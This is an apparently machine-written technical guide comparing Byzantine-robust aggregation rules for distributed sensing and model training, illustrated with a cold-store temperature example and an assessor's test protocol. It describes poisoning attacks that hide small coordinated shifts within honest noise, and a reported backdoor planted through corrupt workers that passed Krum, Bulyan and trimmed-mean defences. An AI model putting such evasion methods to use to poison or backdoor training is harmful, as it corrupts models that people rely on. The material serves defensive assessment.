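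*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, selects one of the submitted vectors. It works like this:

1. For each vector, find its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the vector's score.
3. Return the vector with the lowest score.

With n = 25 and f = 5, each vector is scored against 18 neighbours, at least 13 of which are honest. Scoring it against all the other vectors would be unsafe, because a few corrupt vectors could pull the overall average far from the honest ones, and another corrupt vector placed at that average would then be selected.

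Krum needs n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of sources and f is the number of corrupt ones, so it tolerates up to 11 corrupt sources out of 25. It compares every pair of vectors, so its running time grows with n²d, where d is the length of each vector. This takes very little compute for 25 sources but a lot for thousands.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient g, provided that g is large enough compared with the noise. Specifically, ‖g‖ must exceed η√d·σ, where σ is the noise in one entry, √d·σ is the noise in the whole vector, and η depends on n and f. For five corrupt workers out of 25, η is about 11.3, so the true gradient must be more than 11 times as long as the typical honest error. Workers can meet this condition early in training, or by averaging over more examples. But the gradient shrinks towards zero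 as a model approaches its best settings, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that corrupt workers may then use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

Krum also discards the information in the other n − 1 vectors. A tiny change in one report can also switch Krum's selection to a different vector, a discontinuity that *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) lists as a property of such rules.

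*Multi-Krum* averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, which recovers some of the lost precision. The value of m differs between papers. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* uses n − f, which would be 20 for the cold store, and *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* uses n − f − 2, which would be 18. An assessor who reads "Multi-Krum" in a supplier's documents should ask which m the supplier means.

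### Why distance says less in many dimensions

If each of the d entries of an honest gradient differs from the true value by about σ, the whole gradient is at a distance of about σ√d from the true one. A Byzantine gradient can be wrong by σ√d in a single entry and accurate in all the others, so its distance from the true gradient does not distinguish it from an honest one.

For a temperature, √d is 1 and the problem doesn't arise. For a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000, so a single parameter can be pushed by about 1,000σ. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, show that this leeway is enough to ruin training. They point out that a proof of convergence guarantees only that training will settle somewhere, and a neural network has many bad places to settle.

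They trained a network of about 80,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, with 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones. The Byzantine workers attacked only for the first 50 rounds. Under Krum, and under the medoid (a relative of the geometric median that takes less computation and must pick one of the submitted vectors), the model remained ineffective for at least another 950 rounds. With only nine Byzantine workers, both rules still failed at the original learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Both withstood the attack at a fifth of that rate, but training was needlessly slow.

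Their remedy, *Bulyan*, adds a check on each entry to a distance-based rule. It first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, removing the selected vector from the pool each time, until it has selected n − 2f vectors. Then, for each entry, it finds the median of the selected vectors' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. A vector that is extreme in one entry may get through the first stage, but the second stage ignores its value for that entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, on average, each entry of the result differs from the honest values by at most a constant multiple of one entry's ordinary noise, instead of about √d times that noise.

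With nine Byzantine workers out of 39, Bulyan reached the same accuracy as an average of the honest gradients alone. Its computation still grows with n²d, but it needs n ≥ 4f + 3. With 25 sources, the cold store can meet this for at most five corrupt ones, and the second stage then averages only five values per entry. With no corrupt workers, Bulyan slowed learning unless each worker used reasonably large batches of images. The leeway it leaves an attacker, about one entry's noise, is as large as the small biases at issue in the cold store.

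A simpler rule is to check every group of n − f vectors and average the most tightly clustered one. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this rule too, but only with a few workers. With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups, so a single update would take more than five months at a billion groups per second.

### Clipping

*Clipping* keeps every report but limits how far each one can pull. It starts from a guess y, such as the previous estimate, and updates it:

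new y = y + (1/n) × [clip(x₁ − y) + … + clip(xₙ − y)]

where clip(v) leaves v alone if its length is at most a threshold τ, and otherwise shortens it to length τ. Suppose that τ is 1 °C, the guess is 4 °C, 20 sensors read exactly 4 °C and five report 1,000 °C. Each false report adds 1/25 = 0.04 °C, so the first update raises the estimate by 0.2 °C. Further updates bring the error to 0.25 °C, where the pull of the honest sensors balances the rest. If the five read 4.5 °C instead, clipping leaves them alone and the result is the ordinary mean, 4.1 °C.

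Each pass takes about as much computation as a mean, but τ is hard to choose. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, note that a very large τ gives the mean and a very small one returns the initial guess, while the threshold in earlier proofs depends on the variance of the honest reports, which the operator doesn't know. Their version resets τ at every pass to the distance from y to the 2f-th farthest report. It needs n > 3f, so it tolerates at most eight corrupt sources out of 25. For f = 5, the squared error remaining from a bad starting guess halves with each pass.

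### A common measure of robustness

Chen and colleagues' measure of the harm from a wrong f̂, κ, comes from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). It also works for vectors. The error is then the distance from the result to the honest mean, and the variance is the average squared distance of the honest reports from that mean. A rule's error is therefore at most √κ times the spread of the honest reports, which is the square root of that variance. Later papers, including *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) and *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), use the same definition. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is also the value Chen and colleagues' formula gives when f̂ = f.

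The table applies published limits to the cold store, with f = 5, n = 25 and an honest spread of 0.5 °C. The limits for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. The limit for clipping comes from Gaucher and colleagues, and the rest come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | Proved limit on κ | κ for 5 of 25 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
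| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(n − f)² / (n − 2f)² | 7.1 | 1.33 °C |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f) / (n − 2f) | 7.8 | 1.39 °C |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | a longer formula | 4.4 | 1.05 °C |
| Trimmed mean, b = f | 6f(n − f) / (n − 2f)² | 2.7 | 0.82 °C |
| Self-tuning clipping | 2f / (n − 3f) | 1.0 | 0.50 °C |
| Best possible | f / (n − 2f) | 0.33 | 0.29 °C |

These limits are much larger than the 0.16 °C calculated for the median because they cover every possible arrangement of honest readings, including very lopsided ones. They are also only what has been proved, and a rule may do much better than its proven limit, so ranking rules by their published limits can give the wrong order.

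Bareilles and colleagues deal with this by defining κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. Each rule then has a single κ*, which proofs can bound from above and below. Practitioners had preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for years without a proof that the usual version of Multi-Krum is robust. Blanchard and colleagues had sketched a proof for a slower version that reruns Krum m times, but left the version that scores the vectors only once as an open problem. Bareilles and colleagues now prove that this version is robust too. For five corrupt sources out of 25, they bound κ* between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum and between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum. These ranges favour Multi-Krum, but they overlap, so they don't establish which rule has the lower κ* for a group of this size.

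The lower limit for Multi-Krum comes from a case in which fifteen honest sensors read 4 °C, five honest ones read 3 °C, and five corrupt ones read 4.99 °C. The corrupt readings are slightly closer to the majority than the 3 °C readings are, so Multi-Krum discards the 3 °C readings and averages the other 20. It returns about 4.25 °C, while the honest mean is 3.75 °C.

The published limit on the trimmed mean's error is loose. Raising a report never lowers a trimmed mean, so five corrupt sensors push it furthest in one direction by reporting values far above everyone else's. With b = 5, the rule then averages the top 15 of the 20 honest readings. The average of three quarters of a set of numbers can exceed the average of the whole set by at most √(1/3) standard deviations. The squared error is therefore at most a third of the honest variance, which is the best possible value. The same argument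 works for each entry of a vector. Gaucher and colleagues rank their clipping rule ahead of the trimmed mean by comparing published limits, but in the worst case the trimmed mean is at least as good.

Even the best possible rule has a worst-case error of 0.29 °C here, so five sensors can move the result by 0.1 °C without violating any guarantee in the table.

Allouah and colleagues also propose *nearest neighbour mixing*, a step applied before any of these rules when honest sources really differ from one another. It replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, itself included. If the rule that follows has robustness κ, the combination has robustness of at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). With one corrupt source out of 25, this improves Krum's guarantee considerably. With five, the bound is 2(κ + 1), which is worse than κ, so mixing does not improve the cold store's proven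 guarantee at that level of corruption, although it may still help in practice.

### Guarantees for very large models

Whether a guarantee gets worse with dimension depends on how it measures the spread of the honest reports. The definition above adds up the variance in all d entries, so the allowed error grows with d even when κ doesn't. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) uses the average distance instead of the average squared distance. With that measure, its bound for the coordinate-wise median gains a factor of √d, but its bound for the geometric median doesn't.

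*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, the spread of honest reports in the direction where they vary most. By that standard, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are all weak, because their error can grow with √d, where d is the number of parameters. If five corrupt sources move each parameter's median by 0.32σ, they move the whole vector by 0.32σ√d, or about 320σ for a million parameters.

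Rules whose error doesn't grow with d already existed, but they were too slow for large models. Lee and colleagues' rule, RandEigen, is nearly as fast as averaging. It first compresses the vectors to far fewer dimensions in a way that roughly preserves distances. It then finds the direction in which the compressed vectors vary most and removes vectors at random, favoring those farther from the average along that direction. It repeats this until the largest variation stops changing, then averages the original versions of the remaining vectors. The idea is that corrupt vectors can move the average far only by shifting it in the same direction, which increases the variation along that direction.

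In experiments, RandEigen countered the ten attacks tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack. With more than 8,000 dimensions, it was over 300 times faster than the earlier filtering method. The proof requires that at most one source in 12 is corrupt, or two sensors out of 25, although the method still worked in tests with one in five corrupt. Even at one in 12, the proof allows an error of about 116 times the spread of the honest reports. That is far better than a factor of √d, which is about 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters, but for temperature sensors with an honest spread of 0.5 °C it would allow an error of 58 °C.

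Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their rule leaves two problems unsolved. Corrupt reports can always be so close to honest ones that no statistical method can separate them, and an attack that biases each training step only slightly might still succeed over many steps.

### Which rule suits which input

All of these rules need several independent reports on the same question, so none helps with the quinces that only one labeler grades. For yes-or-no confirmations, a majority vote is the median of zeros and ones, so it has the median's strengths and weaknesses. The table gives a reasonable starting rule for each kind of input.

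| Input | Rule | Corrupt sources it tolerates | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from sources the operator fully trusts | Mean | None | One fault can move the result without limit |
| 25 temperatures from one hall | Trimmed mean, or median if f is very uncertain | b for the trimmed mean, 12 for the median | Five sensors 0.5 °C high move the result by about 0.09 °C |
| Several labelers' grades for one photograph | Median | Fewer than half | A lean that most labelers share |
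| Five yes-or-no confirmations | Majority vote | 2 | One dishonest vote can decide a close case |
| A lorry's position from several trackers | Geometric median | Fewer than half | Corrupt trackers that all pull the same way |
| Measurements with a reliable earlier estimate | Self-tuning clipping | Fewer than a third | Biases smaller than the threshold pass unchanged |
| Gradients from a few dozen sources | Trimmed mean, or Bulyan if n ≥ 4f + 3 | b for the trimmed mean, (n − 3)/4 for Bulyan | Small pushes in many parameters at once |
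| Gradients for a very large model, from many sources | RandEigen | One in 12 by proof, one in five in tests | A slight bias repeated over many steps |

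## Testing the rule against small coordinated shifts

A rule's guarantees limit the harm from extreme reports. The assessor needs a separate test for a group whose reports all look ordinary, and starts by calculating how far f sources can shift their reports together while staying within the spread of honest reports.

### The largest shift that noise can hide

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, gave the standard calculation. Earlier work had assumed that anyone who wanted to ruin a model would have to send values far from the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues pointed out that honest values already vary, and that a group can use this variation as cover. The median follows the majority, so f sources that all report the same slightly high value need only enough honest reports above it to make up a majority. That number is

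s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 24 corrupt sources out of 50, s is 2. The group doesn't have to recruit these two, because ordinary noise pushes some honest reports that high anyway. The largest shift that works, z, in units of σ, is the one that leaves s of the n − f honest reports above it on average:

Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f)

For 24 corrupt sources out of 50, the right-hand side is 24/26, or 0.923, and z is about 1.43.

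The first version that Baruch and colleagues posted has (n − s)/n instead, which gives 0.96 and a shift of 1.75σ. That can't be right for honest noise, because only 4% of honest reports lie more than 1.75σ above the average. That is about one report out of 26, and the group needs two. A review published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, quotes the formula with n − f, as do later papers, including one by Schroth and colleagues. Assessors should use the formula with n − f.

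| Sources | Corrupt | Honest reports needed (s) | Hidden shift, honest sources only | Hidden shift, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.43σ | 1.75σ |
| 50 | 12 | 14 | 0.34σ | 0.58σ |
| 25 | 5 | 8 | 0.25σ | 0.47σ |

The last row is the cold store, where 0.25σ is about 0.13 °C. Even the better formula describes only an average round. The number of honest sensors above the chosen value varies between rounds, so five sensors reporting 0.25σ too high would have the majority they need in about 58% of rounds. A shift of 0.25σ is therefore a sensible starting point for a test, and larger shifts may also go unnoticed.

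### What the 2019 experiments found

Baruch and colleagues trained one network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a larger one on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). To see how large a shift a model can tolerate, they first moved every parameter from every worker by the same number of standard deviations, without any defence in place. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent.

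| Shift | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5σ | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1σ | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5σ | 77.8 | 17.5 |

The harder task suffered more. Workers disagree more about the photographs, so σ is larger and a shift of 1σ moves the model further.

They then corrupted only 20% of the workers on CIFAR10, shifting their values by 1σ. Krum, which selects a single worker's vector, lost 66% of its accuracy. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a check on each entry, lost 52%, and a form of trimmed mean lost 45%. These must be relative losses, since the starting accuracy was only 59.6%, so the Bulyan model ended at about 29%. This is the source of the often repeated finding that a fifth of the workers can halve a model's accuracy. With Krum, corrupting 5% of the workers was enough to cut accuracy by a third.

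Plain averaging did best, with a loss of 28%. It includes every corrupt report but dilutes it, so 20% of the workers shifting by 1σ move the average by only 0.2σ. Krum can select a corrupt vector as its entire result. In a model with many parameters and independent noise, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2σ²d. A corrupt vector shifted by zσ in every entry is at a squared distance of about (1 + z²)σ²d from each honest vector and zero from the other corrupt vectors, which are identical. With five corrupt sources out of 25, Krum adds up the squared distances to each vector's 18 nearest neighbours. An honest vector scores about 36σ²d for any z above 1, while a corrupt one scores about 14(1 + z²)σ²d, because four of its neighbours are copies. The corrupt vector has the lower score as long as z is below about 1.25, so Krum selects it and the model takes the full shift in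 every parameter.

A check for duplicates would catch exact copies. It would not catch a group whose members each add a little noise of their own.

These accuracy tests used larger shifts than the theory allows. For 12 corrupt workers out of 51, the honest-only formula gives 0.36σ and the original formula gives 0.60σ, but the MNIST test used 1.5σ. The results show that these rules let through shifts of 1σ or more, which is a worse failing than the formula predicts. The tests did not measure how much damage a shift of 0.36σ would do.

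Another of their experiments did stay within the limit. Twelve of 51 workers tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, while keeping every parameter within 0.2σ of the average. On MNIST, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all failed to stop it. The finished models gave the attackers' chosen answer for at least 99.9% of images with the trigger, compared with 37% under plain averaging, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR10, the backdoor worked in 81% to 95% of cases under the three robust rules, and ordinary accuracy fell by four to eight points. Small shifts seem better suited to a narrow purpose than to general sabotage, so an operator who watches only overall accuracy could miss them.

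One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the message of *A Little Is Enough* was a tautology, since defences naturally fail outside the conditions they assume. The objection is partly right, as the abstract of the published version states that the attack works if the variance between honest workers is high enough. But the paper also found that this variance is high enough in quite ordinary training, even on handwritten digits. An assessor can measure this variance to check whether a defence's assumptions hold.

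### Averaging each source over time

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that a cleverer rule of the same type would not have helped. Their result covers any method whose output stays the same when someone shuffles the sources' names in each round. That includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, none of which keeps track of who reported what last time. For any such method there is a training problem on which an error of at least the order of

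δσ² / μ

remains, where δ is the corrupt share of sources and μ describes how sharply the model's error curves around its best settings. The number of rounds doesn't appear, so longer training doesn't remove the error.

The proof applies only when the number of corrupt sources is at least 4(1 + ln t) for t rounds. That is 23 sources for 100 rounds, so the proof does not strictly cover five sensors. The cold store's false alarms still follow the same pattern, and averaging the medians from 25 rounds made the alarm wrong more often.

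The remedy is to average each source's own reports over time before combining them. In training, the usual form of this is *momentum*, a running average in which older values gradually fade:

new average = (1 − β) × latest report + β × old average

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten reports. Averaging reduces independent noise to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) of its original size, which is √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23, but leaves a steady shift unchanged. If a group of 12 out of 50 shifts by 0.34σ, the shift is well inside the honest spread in any one round, but after averaging it is 0.34/0.23, or about 1.5 times the spread that remains.

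| β | Remaining noise | A 0.34σ shift, in units of remaining noise | A 0.25σ shift, in the same units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no averaging) | 1.00σ | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 4.7 | 3.6 |

Karimireddy and colleagues use a rougher estimate, which multiplies the variance by 1 − β. For β = 0.9, that leaves noise of 0.32σ, about as large as the shift of 0.34σ, so the conclusion is much the same.

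The order of averaging and taking the median affects the false alarm rate. Suppose again that the hall is at 3.95 °C, the alarm is set at 4 °C, and five sensors read 0.5 °C too high. If the system finds the median in each round and then averages 25 medians, it raises a false alarm about 95% of the time. Averaging each sensor over the 25 rounds first, then taking the median of those averages, lowers the rate to about 25%. This reduces the noise in each unbiased sensor's average to only 0.1 °C, so the five biased averages are 5σ above the others and count simply as high reports. They still raise the median by about 0.03 °C. Both methods use the same readings, and the extra computation is negligible.

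For training, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule makes the remaining error shrink as the number of rounds T grows, roughly in proportion to

√(σ²/T × (1/n + δ))

With 25 honest workers, the bracketed term is 0.04. If five of them are corrupt, it is 0.24, so training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy, ignoring constants. The paper also reports experiments with the 2019 attack on CIFAR10, using the same mix of workers. Momentum improved nearly every rule tested. The paper's own rule, which clips each report's distance from the previous round's result, came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

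These results depend on the same sources being corrupt throughout. If a different group could misbehave in each round, the impossibility result would apply to every method, including those with a memory. A cold-store labeler who can drop one account and open another starts again with a clean history, so the identity checks that limit f also protect the averaging. The proof for the clipping rule covers only up to 10% corrupt workers, although the rule still worked at 20% in the test.

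Averaging also delays the system's response to real changes. If the hall warms suddenly by 2 °C, an average with β = 0.9 shows about 1.3 °C of the rise after ten rounds. An operator with fast-spoiling stock may want the slower rule for ordinary control and a faster, cruder alarm for breakdowns.

### How later attacks and defences fared

A group that knows about the averaging can still hide by keeping its shift within the smaller spread. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) and *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) both scale the 2019 attack to the spread of the momentum vectors. Averaging over time therefore doesn't stop the attack, but for 12 sources out of 50 and β = 0.9, it reduces the hidden shift from 0.34σ to about 0.08σ.

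Özfatura and colleagues also found a weakness in the clipping rule. The rule measures how far each report is from the previous result, which the server sends to all workers, so attackers can place their reports close to that result and escape most of the clipping. An attack that did this while pushing at right angles to the honest direction reduced test accuracy by up to 33%. It also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The researchers then proposed a modified defence that withstood the attack in their tests.

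Schroth and colleagues chose the corrupt reports more systematically, placing them where the sensitivity curve, which plots a rule's response to an added report, is highest. In simulations with 30 agents, this did more damage than the 2019 method to the rules they compared, and it reduced a digit classifier that used one standard robust average to random guessing. The harm depended on the direction of the shifts as well as their size. It was smallest when the corrupt agents chose a new random direction in each round and their pushes partly cancelled out.

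Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023) first tried the idea in a smaller study, *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*. They suggested that operators might defend themselves by switching between rules at random, so that nobody can prepare for a particular one. In their later analysis they are less hopeful, because the sensitivity curve of a random mixture is the average of its members' curves, so one weak rule makes the whole mixture weak. They left open the problem of finding an optimal attack on a version of clipping in which each agent measures from its own value.

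Defences that use information from earlier rounds have had mixed results. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes the 2019 method as the hardest attack proposed up to then. The paper's own defence, SafeGuard, withstood the attack by tracking workers over many rounds and removing those that drifted away from the rest. SafeGuard did much worse in a recent medical test. For *Bant*, a 2026 conference paper, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation from the heart recordings of five hospitals, two of which carried out the 2019 attack. Each score in the table is the square root of the product of two shares, the share of ill patients the model caught and the share of healthy patients it cleared. A perfect model scores 1, and one that gives everybody the same answer scores 0.

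| Defence | No attack | Two of five hospitals corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.956 | 0.125 |
| SafeGuard | 0.957 | 0.010 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.017 |
| Clipping | 0.949 | 0.530 |
| Clipping after nearest neighbour mixing | 0.954 | 0.876 |
| Bant | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Without an attack, these methods are almost impossible to tell apart, so a trial run with honest sources won't help a buyer choose between them. Nearest neighbour mixing helped a lot here, even though its proven guarantee is modest.

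Bant keeps 100 public heart recordings on the server and tests each hospital's update on them. It gives more weight to updates that lower the error and ignores those that raise it for that round. FLTrust also relies on trusted data and failed, so trusted data alone is evidently not enough.

Bant's success may not carry over to very small biases. An update that is only slightly wrong will usually still lower the error on 100 recordings, in which case it would keep its weight.

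Another option is to have several sources do the same work. In DRACO, workers compute overlapping gradients so that the server can compare answers that should agree. The method does not rely on assumptions about what corrupt workers send. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why Baruch and colleagues had not tested it. Karimireddy and colleagues object that such methods need an operator who controls what every worker computes, as in a data centre. The cold store has this control over its labelers' work, since it can send the same photograph to several of them.

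### How much a minor insider would have to know

Most of these attackers know far more than a warehouse technician does. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum and Variance Reduction* (2026) tests against an attacker who knows the data of all clients. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adds five extra messages to those from 20 honest workers, and one of its attacks uses the current messages and the rule's output to choose among only four candidates.

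In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) question how much published attacks achieve under realistic conditions once simple defences are in place. *BadSampler* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the number of clients, the share that is corrupt and the attacker's knowledge. The complaint about the corrupt share has less force for the cold store, where one bad factory batch accounts for five of the 25 sensors. Corrupting a fifth of the phones that train a keyboard model would be an enormous task.

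The objection about the attacker's knowledge is better founded. Baruch and colleagues argue that corrupt workers can estimate the honest average and spread from their own data if they are a representative portion of the whole. The NeurIPS reviewers asked what a representative portion was, and whether the 12 corrupt workers in the experiments had really worked without seeing anyone else's data. In the cold store, an attacker who pools the true readings of five sensors can estimate the hall's temperature in a given round only to within 0.5/√5, or about 0.22 °C. That error is larger than the 0.13 °C shift the attacker would be trying to hide, so the attacker can't aim the shift precisely enough.

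The biased sources don't need to know about each other. If each adds the same half degree to its own reading every round, each round's median still shifts by about 0.09 °C. This constant bias requires almost no inside knowledge, whereas the elaborate attacks need it to maximize a group's effect.

### A short test protocol

The assessor runs the test on a copy of the system, with recorded data.

1. Set the tolerance before looking at any results. This is the largest error, or the largest number of changed decisions, that the operation can accept. For a hall at 3.95 °C with an alarm at 4 °C, it is 0.05 °C.
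2. Measure the honest spread in the reports as the rule receives them, after any averaging over time. For training, also measure the variance of the gradients relative to their length. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) compares this ratio with the limits that two robust rules need, at different batch sizes. If the ratio is above the limit, the rule's guarantee doesn't apply.
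3. Pick groups of up to f sources that one failure could corrupt together, such as a factory batch or an employment agency, and calculate z for each group.
4. Shift each group's reports by z, by 1σ and by 2σ, upwards and downwards. The larger sizes belong in the test because the rules of 2019 let them through.
5. Repeat this for attackers who know only their own data, for attackers who share data with one another, and for attackers who see everything. *ByGARS* (2020) uses these levels of knowledge in its simulations.
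6. Run every test in pairs, one honest and one shifted, from the same saved state and with the same data and random numbers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* does this for ten random seeds. Each run should last as long as the gap between audits, so that slow drift has time to build up.

The rule passes if the average difference between the paired runs, plus twice its standard error, stays below the tolerance for every group, shift size and direction. This must hold both for attackers who know only their own data and for those who share their data with each other. If the rule fails only against attackers who see everything, the operator can keep it but should restrict who can read other sources' reports.

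In calculations for the cold store, the mean fails this test because five sensors shifted by 1σ move it by 0.10 °C. The median of each round also fails, moving by 0.09 °C for the same shift and 0.15 °C for a 2σ shift. The rule passes if the system first averages each sensor's readings with β = 0.9, because five sensors can then move the median by only about 0.04 °C, whatever they report. That figure assumes that the noise in honest sensors is independent from round to round and that no honest sensor has a lasting offset.

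## Checking the assumptions behind the guarantees

The cold store's averaged median passed its test on the assumption that no honest sensor has a lasting offset, which is true of few real halls. If some sensors hang near the door and others near the cooling unit, their lasting offsets might have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Averaging with β = 0.9 would cut the noise from 0.5 °C to about 0.11 °C but would not reduce the offsets, so the honest readings would still have a spread of about 0.32 °C. Five corrupt sensors could then move the median by about 0.10 °C, twice the tolerance. The rule passes only if the offsets have a standard deviation below about 0.1 °C.

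The theorems also assume limited noise, a known f, fixed identities, a trusted server and reports from every source in every round. An assessor can check most of these assumptions against the operation's records. Differences between honest sources deserve the most attention, since no rule can fully compensate for them.

### Honest sources that differ

To measure heterogeneity, the operator averages each sensor's readings over a long period. After 100 rounds, independent noise has shrunk to 0.05 °C, so if the sensors' averages still differ by 0.3 °C, nearly all of that gap reflects real differences between the sensors. The operator can give all labelers the same 200 photographs and compare their average grades. In papers on training, ζ usually denotes the spread between honest sources' gradients, and σ denotes the noise within each source.

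Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, explain that because of these differences, the server can't tell whether a source that sends a strange update is malicious or holds unusual and valuable data.

Take 25 sensors, of which 20 read 3 °C and five read 5 °C, and let f be 5. Perhaps the five warm sensors are corrupt, in which case the honest mean is 3 °C. Or perhaps they are honest and hang beside the door, while five of the others are corrupt and merely repeat the cooler reading. The honest sensors are then 15 at 3 °C and five at 5 °C, with a mean of 3.5 °C. The rule receives the same 25 numbers either way, so it must give the same answer. An answer of 3.25 °C is wrong by 0.25 °C in both cases, and any other answer is wrong by more in one of them. Waiting for more readings doesn't help, because the sensors can go on like this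 for a year. In general, if f sources differ from the rest by D, every rule risks an error of at least

D × f / (2(n − f))

Allouah and colleagues use the same pair of cases to prove that κ can't be lower than f/(n − 2f). A rule with any κ guarantee must return exactly 3 °C here, in case the warm sensors are corrupt. If they are honest, that answer is wrong by 0.5 °C. The variance of the honest readings is then 0.75, and 0.5²/0.75 is 1/3, which is the limit for five corrupt sensors out of 25. The rule therefore can't return 3.25 °C, halfway between the two correct answers, and its worst error is twice the unavoidable minimum.

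For training, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any algorithm can be left with an error of at least the order of

δζ² / μ

where δ is again the corrupt share and μ the curvature of the model's error. Momentum can't remove this error, because it averages away only the noise within each source. Halving the corrupt share halves the limit, but halving ζ cuts it to a quarter, so it pays to make honest sources more alike. The cold store can do this for its labelers by dealing out photographs at random instead of always sending one grower's fruit to the same person.

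Training can avoid the limit if one model can fit every honest source at once. All the honest gradients are then zero at the best settings, so the honest sources agree more as training proceeds and a corrupt source stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best settings, provided that the differences between honest gradients are small enough relative to the average gradient. Large models often come close to fitting every honest source, but no model can do so if two honest labelers give the same photograph a 6 and a 7.

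Heterogeneity can also lower the number of corrupt sources that training tolerates. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that the usual assumption, a fixed limit on ζ, fails even for ordinary least-squares regression, where the gap between two sources' gradients can grow without limit as the parameters move. They assume instead that

ζ² ≤ G² + B² × ‖average honest gradient‖²

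so the sources may differ more when the model is far from its best settings. They prove that the breakdown point then falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²). With B² = 1, training on data from 25 sources tolerates at most eight corrupt ones. With B² = 3, the breakdown point is one fifth, so five corrupt sources are already too many.

Averaging temperatures doesn't have this problem. If sensor i's error is ½(θ − xᵢ)², where θ is the estimate, its gradient is θ − xᵢ, so the difference between two sensors' gradients doesn't depend on θ. B is therefore zero, and the limit stays at one half. The operator can estimate B for the grading model in a trial run with trusted labelers, by plotting the squared spread of their gradients against the squared length of the average gradient. The slope is roughly B².

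### Bucketing and nearest neighbour mixing

Many robust rules do much worse on varied data than these limits require. If 13 sensors read 5 °C and 12 read 3 °C, and none is corrupt, the mean is 4.04 °C, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 5 °C.

Karimireddy and colleagues found the same failure when they trained a model to read handwritten digits. In one test, 20 honest workers held different kinds of digits, some far more common than others. In another, the data were balanced, but five of 25 workers were corrupt and copied one honest worker. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without *bucketing*, the remedy they propose.

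| Rule | All honest | All honest, with bucketing | Five copying | Five copying, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When the workers were honest, models trained with the first three robust rules learned the common digits but largely failed to learn the rare ones. In the copying test, no filter could reject the corrupt reports, because each one was identical to a genuine report. The corrupt reports did harm by giving one worker's data six times its proper weight.

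Bucketing shuffles the reports, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. This divides the variance between honest reports by s, but one corrupt report spoils its group's average. With s = 2, the 25 sensors form 13 groups, and the median can withstand the five that five corrupt sensors can spoil. With s = 3, there are only nine groups, so five spoiled groups are a majority. Krum's proof holds only if fewer than a quarter of the groups are bad, so it doesn't cover any bucketing when five of the 25 sensors are corrupt.

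With a suitable s, bucketing reduces the geometric median's error to the order of the theoretical minimum, but only on average over the shuffles. Allouah and colleagues object that this randomness weakens the worst-case guarantee. Their method, nearest neighbour mixing, is deterministic and averages each report with its nearest neighbours. They tested both methods on handwritten digits with 17 workers whose data differed greatly, using five kinds of attack. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack.

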